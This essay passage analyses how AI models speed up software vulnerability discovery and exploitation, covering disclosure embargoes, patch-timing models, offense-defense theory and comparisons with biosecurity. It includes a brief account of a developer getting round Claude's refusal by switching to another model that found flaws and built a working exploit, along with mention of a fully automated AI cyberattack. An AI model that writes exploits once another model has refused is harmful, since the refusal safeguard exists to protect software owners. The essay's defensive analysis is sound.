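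Google found the tool on a server that its operators had left exposed. The server also held data from victims, mostly French media, entertainment and education websites, though some of that data may have been obtained by more conventional attack scripts found there. Such tools trade stealth for speed and leave obvious traces, as Otto (2026) notes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Defenders may therefore detect these attacks more easily, but only after the attacks begin.

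### A rumor of a flaw

Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, maintains cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. In August 2026, someone who had used Claude Fable told him privately that cohttp could let outsiders access files they shouldn't see. Before studying the fix, he asked his own AI agent to look for similar flaws. Claude refused, but the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro found several, and his agent produced a working exploit against his own test server in under a minute.

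He then posted a fix publicly for other developers to review, which normally takes a few days. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving requests that tried the same kind of attack.

The first observation is the stronger one. Madhavapeddy knew which library to examine and roughly what was wrong, and a model did the rest, so a vague message on a mailing list might be enough for an attacker. The ten-minute figure is less certain because automated scanners constantly try this old type of attack on websites, and the requests may have had nothing to do with his fix. He also mentions two cases with clearer dates. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, nine hours after the advisory, although nobody had published an exploit. For Langflow, which people use to build AI applications, the first attempt came after 20 hours.

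### The strain on embargoes

An embargo works only as long as nobody else learns of the flaw. In the spring of 2026, security researcher Hyunwoo Kim realized that the fixes for a Linux flaw called Copy Fail were incomplete. He posted a further patch publicly without drawing attention to its purpose, and told a closed list of Linux security engineers why it mattered. Someone outside the list noticed the patch, understood it and published an explanation, which ended the embargo. Another researcher had independently reported the same flaw only nine hours after Kim did.

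A long embargo is risky when rediscovery is common. If there is a 1 percent chance each day that someone else finds a given flaw, the chance that it stays secret for 90 days is 40 percent, compared with 74 percent for 30 days and 93 percent for a week. At a tenth of that daily rate, the 90-day chance rises to 91 percent. Nobody has measured the true rate, but Project Zero and Anthropic both cited independent rediscovery when they shortened their deadlines.

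On a mailing list for open-source security in April, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that people should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public. Tarreau (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that he was increasingly doing so. The rule seems too strong in general, since models given the same code do not always find the same flaws, but it is a reasonable precaution for flaws that are easy to find.

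People break embargoes too, and *vulnerability embargos are dead* (Jericho, 2026) points out that they did so long before language models. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) describes how a company published details of a serious flaw in November, about six hours before the embargo ended and before the vendor had released its patch. Space Rogue's employer, Semgrep, had received less than a day's notice, which it used to add protections to its product.

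Even a very short embargo can therefore help. jefftk favors them, arguing that AI can also help defenders do more in the time they have. But such a short embargo helps only people who can act on a day's notice, and many volunteer maintainers cannot do that.

### Two exploited flaws out of 442

Known attacks do not suggest that AI is supplying attackers with dangerous flaws on a large scale. Anthropic's models have found thousands of flaws, and VulnCheck attributes 442 CVEs to the company. By 9 November it knew of attacks on only two of those CVEs, or 0.45 percent. Its July report covered a broader group of 1,061 flaws that various people had found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, close to the overall rate of 1.4 percent. VulnCheck concluded that the impact of AI-assisted discovery had been "real but modest".

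At a rate of 1.4 percent, one would expect about six of the 442 flaws to be exploited. Two were, but chance could explain a difference this small. Many of the flaws were also only weeks or months old, and in VulnCheck's data about 61 percent of exploited flaws were first attacked more than a month after publication.

The count is good evidence that attackers do not exploit most AI-found flaws soon after publication. It is much weaker evidence about what attackers could do with the same models. A flaw usually receives a CVE number when its fix becomes public, so the count leaves out most flaws that maintainers have not yet patched. It also leaves out flaws that attackers find themselves, such as the one behind the May exploit. The count would also be low if Project Glasswing were working, with owners installing patches before anyone attacked.

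A small share of flaws can still do a lot of damage. The PaperCut campaign needed only two to reach hundreds of organizations.

### A model of patching against exploitation

A simple model shows how the speeds of owners and attackers combine. Suppose a patch comes out on day 0 and owners patch half of the remaining systems every *h* days. An exploit arrives on day *a*. The share of systems still open to it is

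share open = 2^(−*a*/*h*)

If *h* is 30 and *a* is 5, the share is 2^(−1/6), or 89 percent. If *h* falls to 5 and *a* stays the same, the share falls to 50 percent. The table shows the share for different values of *h* and *a*.

| Unpatched share halves every | Exploit on day 1 | Day 5 | Day 15 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 98% | 89% | 71% | 50% |
| 15 days | 95% | 79% | 50% | 25% |
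| 5 days | 87% | 50% | 13% | 2% |
| 1 day | 50% | 3% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The model assumes that every patch works, that attackers can reach all systems equally easily, and that owners patch no faster when they hear of attacks. It also leaves out firewalls and other temporary protection.

When attacks begin on day 1 instead of day 5, slow owners are only slightly worse off, because most of their systems would still have been unpatched on day 5. For owners who halve their unpatched share every five days, the share unpatched when attacks begin rises from 50 to 87 percent. They are still much safer than slow owners, because their systems do not stay unpatched for long. Averaged over all systems, the exposure window is about 1.44 × *h* × the share unpatched when attacks begin, where *h* is the time an owner takes to halve the unpatched share. The next table compares possible improvements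 to the slow case.

| Change | Share open when the exploit arrives | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None (*h* = 30, *a* = 5) | 89% | 38.6 days |
| Attackers need 10 days instead of 5 | 79% | 34.4 days |
| Owners patch twice as fast (*h* = 15) | 79% | 17.2 days |
| Owners patch six times as fast (*h* = 5) | 50% | 3.6 days |

If attackers take twice as long to produce an exploit, or owners patch twice as fast, the same share of systems is still unpatched on the day the exploit arrives. But faster patching also fixes the remaining systems sooner, so it reduces exposure by more than half, while delaying attackers reduces it by 11 percent. Keeping technical details secret for a few more days after a patch is released therefore helps less than getting owners to install it faster.

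In a zero-day attack, every system is vulnerable from the start. If attacks begin a week before the patch is released, average exposure is about 50 days for the slow owners and 14 for those with *h* = 5. Releasing the patch a week earlier shortens exposure by seven days for both groups, which is half of the quick owners' exposure but only a seventh of the slow owners'. Faster discovery and repair therefore most benefit people who already install patches quickly.

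The model's least realistic assumption is that every owner patches eventually. If 10 percent never do, and the exploit again arrives on day 5, the neglected systems add 36 days to average exposure over the first year. When owners patch slowly, with *h* at 30 days, exposure averages about 71 days, and cutting *h* to 5 days reduces it to 39. Cutting *h* from 5 days to 1 saves only about three more days, while halving the number of neglected systems saves 18. Slow owners gain most from patching faster, but once most systems receive patches within days, finding the neglected ones reduces exposure far more than further speed does.

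The share of neglected systems is hard to estimate. Verizon's figures do not measure it, because a single forgotten device keeps a flaw from counting as fully fixed.

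## Whether automation favours defence, and what carries over beyond software

Patching sooner limits the damage from each flaw, but new flaws keep appearing. Automation would help defenders much more if it eventually left attackers with few flaws to exploit. People disagree about whether it will, partly because attackers can use the same tools.

### Advantages on each side

Defenders can search for flaws first, because developers can test code before they release it. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw that Big Sleep found in 2024 before it reached an official release, so users were not affected. A company that writes private software also has the source code, while an outsider has only the compiled program or, for a web service, only its replies. And one fix by the developers can eventually protect every user, whereas an attacker has to break into each system separately.

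Having the source code gives defenders less of an advantage than it might seem, because much important software is open source and the machines in the 2016 contest already found flaws in compiled programs.

The classic argument on the other side is that attackers need only one flaw, while defenders have to remove them all. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* cites the computer scientist Ross Anderson, who argued that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours the attacker for this reason. If a program has 100 flaws and defenders have a 99 percent chance of fixing each one, there is still a 63 percent chance that at least one survives.

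However, an attacker also has to find a surviving flaw. If attackers have a 10 percent chance of finding any given flaw, the chance that they find one the defenders missed is about 9.5 percent. Many attacks also need several flaws. For example, an attacker who takes over a web page in Firefox still has to escape the browser's sandbox. An attack that had to get through three separate layers at those odds would succeed less than 0.1 percent of the time, though a single flaw may be enough against a poorly protected device.

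Attackers also don't have to keep the program working. An exploit that succeeds one time in ten is still useful against a thousand targets, although the failures may set off alarms. Nobody would accept a patch that broke one system in ten. Automation helps attackers more at this step because a model can test an exploit on a copy of the program until it works, while a patch that passes every existing test may still have a fault.

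Finally, attackers need nobody's permission, while a defender with a correct patch may still have to wait for a maintainer, a distributor, a vendor and an owner. A faster model does not shorten those waits. Attackers' advantages are greatest just after a fix becomes public. Because defenders' advantages are greatest before software is released, whether automation favours defence depends heavily on how many flaws developers can catch by then.

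### Attackers gain first, defenders later

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that as both sides invest more, attackers may benefit at first and defenders later. They compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall achieves little because invaders go around it, so the second half is worth far more than the first.

In their model of software, a program has *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them at random, and defenders independently find *D*. Any flaw that defenders find is no longer useful to attackers, so the number left for attackers to use is, on average,

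*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

The table applies this to a program with ten flaws.

| Flaws attackers find | Usable if defenders find as many | Usable if defenders find twice as many, up to ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides search a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives attackers more flaws to use. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, defenders remove them faster than attackers can find new ones. Defenders who search twice as hard reach this turning point sooner and suffer smaller losses before then.

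The model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the flaws found by highly optimized tools might overlap more than those found by people, which would favour defenders. They therefore consider the short-term effect of automation uncertain.

Their model also treats finding a flaw as equivalent to fixing it, which was far from true in 2026. Suppose that both sides find *x* flaws but defenders fix only a share *s* of theirs. Attackers can then use *x* × (1 − *sx*/*N*) flaws. This number can fall as *x* grows only if *s* is more than one half. If *s* is lower than that, more searching by both sides always helps attackers. By November 2026, maintainers had patched 12 percent of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. With *s* at 12 percent, attackers who found all ten flaws in the example could use 8.8 of them. The eventual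 share will be higher, since many of those reports were recent, but it would have to more than quadruple to reach one half.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find the large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than developers introduce new ones. The repair backlog of 2026 suggests that this advantage also requires maintainers to be able to fix what the tools find and owners to install the fixes.

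AI companies expect a similar sequence. In its May 2026 update, Anthropic predicted that models like Mythos Preview would let developers catch bugs before deployment and produce far more secure software, but warned of new risks in the "interim period" while people find flaws faster than they patch them. DeSouza likewise expects "a critical window of risk" before developers build these tools into their work and code becomes harder to exploit than ever. Anthropic and Google both sell such tools, and neither said when the transition would end. Anthropic gave its partners a head start to try to get some of them through it early.

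Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts predictions that a new technology will tip the balance. According to *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?*, a summary of the debate, Tabarrok argues that attack and defense have both improved enormously in computer security and biology without attacks becoming more common relative to overall use. Evidence from early 2026 fits this fairly well, since VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws grew much more slowly than the number of CVEs. But the past balance depended partly on the time attackers needed to build exploits, which gave owners a chance to patch, and that time has been shrinking.

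### Whether the supply of flaws runs down

The hopeful view that automation favours defence depends on software having few enough flaws for defenders to find and fix them all. Rescorla questioned this in 2004, and also asked whether finding and publishing flaws helped at all.

A flaw that nobody else would ever find does no harm. Publishing it with a patch, however, lets attackers use it against everyone who hasn't installed the patch. Let *C*ₚᵤ be the harm from attacks after publication, *C*ₚᵣ the extra harm if attackers first exploit the flaw in secret, and *p* the chance that attackers would eventually discover it themselves. Publishing reduces the expected harm only if

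*p* × (*C*ₚᵣ + *C*ₚᵤ) > *C*ₚᵤ

If secret attacks would do a fifth as much harm as public ones, *p* has to be above 83 percent.

Rescorla tried to estimate *p* from how fast the supply of undiscovered flaws was shrinking. Working from a public database, he could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in old software at a constant rate, which would mean that the supply was hardly shrinking and *p* was close to zero. Even on assumptions that favored publication, it took about 2.5 years to find half the flaws. He also discounted future harm by 3 to 12 percent a year. Assuming that attackers would eventually find every flaw, publishing would then be worthwhile only if secret discovery did 12 to 52 percent more harm than publication. He thought this unlikely, because secret attacks seemed to come to light within about a month and owners patched so slowly that most of the harm came afterward.

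Rescorla's argument is weaker now. In his calculations, attackers took about four years on average to find a given flaw. If they take six months, the same formula implies that publishing a flaw is worthwhile if its secret discovery would do only 1.5 to 6 percent more harm than publication. Rescorla also said that faster patching would make publication more attractive, and that his doubts did not extend to research on automatic discovery. A company that runs its own servers can avoid the tradeoff by fixing a flaw without publishing it.

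Simon (2004) raised the most direct objection in a thread, also titled *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, on a mailing list for cryptographers. He wrote that in his experience people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question that needed more study. Some recent cases support Simon, such as the PHP and Linux flaws that separate finders reported within a day of each other in 2026. But people notice and remember such coincidences, so they don't establish how common rediscovery is.

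### OpenBSD over seven and a half years

Rescorla's database was often wrong about when a flaw had first appeared. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter dated flaws more reliably by tracing 140 vulnerabilities through the complete change history of the operating system OpenBSD. The vulnerabilities had been reported between May 1998 and November 2005, and 87 of them, or 62 percent, were already in the code at the start of that period. This was mostly because so much of the code was old, with 61 percent of the lines in the final version unchanged since the first.

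Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. The number left to find therefore seemed to be shrinking, but slowly, since finding half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models and found one that fit acceptably. They used it to estimate that 67.6 percent of the old flaws had been found by the end of the study, which would leave about 40.

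OpenBSD was a favorable case, because its developers were unusually careful about security. Ozment and Schechter also had no record of how hard people were searching, so some of the decline may have come from people losing interest. At least one serious flaw went unnoticed until Mythos Preview found it in 2026. It was 27 years old, so it must have been in OpenBSD's code for most of the study.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data, ending in 2020. They concluded that both programs had become less vulnerable, but that newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

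A falling number of bug reports may mean only that the current method has found most of what it can. Mozilla's surge of Firefox fixes in April 2026 included many years-old bugs that earlier methods could not find.

### Repeated scans of Linux

WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, from the security company ESET, describes a more recent example involving the Linux kernel. Yan Shoshitaishvili, who helped build Mechanical Phish, and his students at Arizona State University started from a newspaper report that Claude Mythos had found 479 vulnerabilities in the kernel. Using older GPT models, they found about 300. They attributed the difference to how Anthropic had organized the model's work, adopted a similar approach, and found about 600. After training the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities, they found about 1,000. By then, they were finding flaws faster than they could write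 reports and propose fixes.

This is good evidence that the kernel still had many flaws that existing models could find. It does not show whether the number of such flaws is falling, because the team improved its method each time. A better test would be to fix the known flaws and repeat the same search.

Comparing two searches would also help. If independent searches find *a* and *b* flaws, with *m* in common, the total is roughly *a* × *b* ÷ *m*. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. If 100 of the team's first 300 flaws were also among the 479, the estimate for the kernel would be about 1,400 flaws. With an overlap of only 20, it would be about 7,200. The account doesn't include the overlap, and the estimate would probably be too low anyway, because models tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

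In the ESET article, Tony Anscombe suggests that the discovery of software flaws may be heading toward a peak. AI could in principle work through all the software of the past 30 years, after which only better models and new code would lead to new findings. He admits that this may be "misplaced optimism". Microsoft's monthly patches showed no sign of a peak by July, when they covered 622 flaws, up from 169 in April.

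Serious flaws may run out before minor ones. OSS Scanner's November reports on curl, which is well tested, contained only low-severity vulnerabilities. But there is reason for caution, because Anthropic had reported a serious curl flaw in September, four months after the Mythos Preview scan.

### New flaws from AI-written code

Developers keep adding new flaws while defenders find and fix old ones. If developers add *g* flaws a month and defenders find and fix a fraction *k* of the total each month, the number of flaws settles at *g*/*k*. With ten new flaws a month and 2 percent fixed, it settles at 500. If AI raises the fraction fixed to 20 percent, the number falls to 50, but if developers also use AI to write ten times as much code of the same quality, it returns to 500. If ten flaws are added each month and maintainers can fix only eight, the total grows by two a month, however quickly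 machines find them.

The quality of AI-written code therefore matters a great deal. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, write 1,689 programs in situations where security mistakes are common, and about 40 percent were vulnerable. Models have improved so much since then that this figure is a poor guide to current code. The patching studies from early 2026 are more useful, because a patch is also code. Even the best agents wrote some faulty patches that passed every automatic check, although many of these changed how the program behaved without creating a new vulnerability.

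AI can also reduce *g*. A model can check each change before release, as Mozilla plans, or rewrite code so that a class of mistakes becomes harmless, as CodeMender did in parts of libwebp. These protections ship with the original release, so users don't have to install an urgent patch later.

### Active shields and defensive acceleration

The idea of automatic protection is older than these tools. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler, in *Engines of Creation*, used the term "active shield" for any automated or semiautomated system "designed to protect without threatening". He worried mainly about advanced AI and about tiny self-copying machines that could spread faster than people could respond. With such technologies, he wrote, falling a single day behind could be fatal. He wanted the democracies to use their technical lead to build shields before the danger arrived.

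Drexler's example was a defense against nuclear missiles. Weapons that can shoot down missiles can usually also destroy an opponent's defenses, which gives the opponent a reason to fear them. He proposed a system that would sense a launch, assess whether it was a mass attack, and fire only if it was. Nobody could use such a system for an attack or a blockade, and other countries could inspect the design to confirm this.

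A model like Mythos Preview fails this test because it can write an exploit for any flaw it finds. Other parts of cyber defense pass it. Attackers gain no weapon from a compiler that checks the length of every buffer, or from Mozilla's decision to make its shared templates unchangeable. A published patch protects the people who install it but also shows attackers where the flaw was. Tools that search for flaws sped up most in 2026, and they are the hardest to make safe in Drexler's sense.

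Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed a related idea called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He argued that people should put more effort into technologies that favor defense, such as secure software and protection against pandemics, instead of speeding up or slowing down all technology. The "d" also stands for decentralization and democracy, because Buterin did not want safety to depend on a small, powerful group.

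Drexler relied on a leading group of countries, so his plan is closer to Project Glasswing, in which one company chose which defenders would get its model first. OSS-CRS, the free framework for running systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, fits better with Buterin's approach. Anyone can use it, whether to protect their own software or to look for flaws to exploit.

### Software compared with biology

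Tabarrok opens with an imagined argument in which one person fears that AI will help people make bioweapons and another replies that AI will make a vaccine. Software offers some evidence about such races, but it is easier to defend in most relevant ways, so success in defending it would be weak evidence that AI could protect people from disease. Failure would be more worrying, unless it came from something peculiar to software, such as its reliance on unpaid volunteers.

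Failures are usually easier to detect in software than in biology. A sanitizer stops a program when it misuses memory, and a defender can run the same input again to check a patch. An infected person may feel well for days and then have symptoms that resemble those of a common illness. Testing a remedy takes even longer. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech gave a Covid-19 vaccine or a placebo to about 43,000 people, then waited until 170 of them fell ill before calculating how well it worked. That took nearly four months. Software therefore makes protection look much easier than it would be in biology, at least for flaws that cause a crash. Flaws that change a program's behavior without crashing it are closer to the biological case.

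Rehearsal is also far safer in software than in biology. Defenders can attack a copy of a program millions of times without harming anyone, and the finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge practiced this way on real projects. Researchers can test a drug on cells and animals, but the results often differ in people, and deliberately infecting volunteers is acceptable only for some diseases. Studying a dangerous pathogen also risks letting it escape. This again makes protection look easier in software, but attackers can practice on their own copies just as safely, while someone developing a biological weapon has no easy way to test it.

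Copying a patch costs almost nothing and millions of devices can download it on the same day, but a vaccine needs factories, cold storage and someone to give each injection. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, but the US did not authorize it until December. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine. Experience with software therefore makes supplying a biological remedy look much easier than it is. The delay is especially dangerous because a virus multiplies without factories or deliveries. Cleaner indoor air, one of the protections that Buterin favors, avoids part of the problem because one installation protects everyone in a room, although people still have to build and maintain it.

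Software and medicine are more evenly matched when it comes to the authority to deploy a remedy. A browser maker can update most users' browsers automatically because they agreed in advance, and a cloud company can patch its own servers without asking anyone. People can't consent in advance to every future vaccine in the same way. But one medical regulator can approve a vaccine for a whole country, and governments have legal powers to limit the spread of disease. No comparable body can order the owners of private servers to install a patch, and the FBI needed a court's permission just to delete back doors from some of them. Protection looks easier in software where updates are automatic, but getting a patch onto hospital equipment and old routers may be as hard as deploying a remedy in medicine.

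A wrong remedy usually does less lasting harm in software than in medicine, because owners can restore an earlier version. Nearly all the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed in 2024 were working again within ten days. A vaccine can't be removed once someone has received it. In 1955 some batches of polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories contained live virus, which paralyzed about 200 people and killed ten. In 1976 the US vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu that never spread widely, and roughly one in 100,000 developed a form of paralysis as a result. Machines in the 2016 contest similarly lost points by patching programs that nobody attacked.

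Speed makes this last comparison less one-sided. CrowdStrike's faulty rules did their damage in little more than an hour, while a vaccination campaign takes weeks or months, so doctors have time to notice a problem and stop. An automatic biological defense that worked as fast as a software update would not leave that time, and its mistakes would be much harder to undo.
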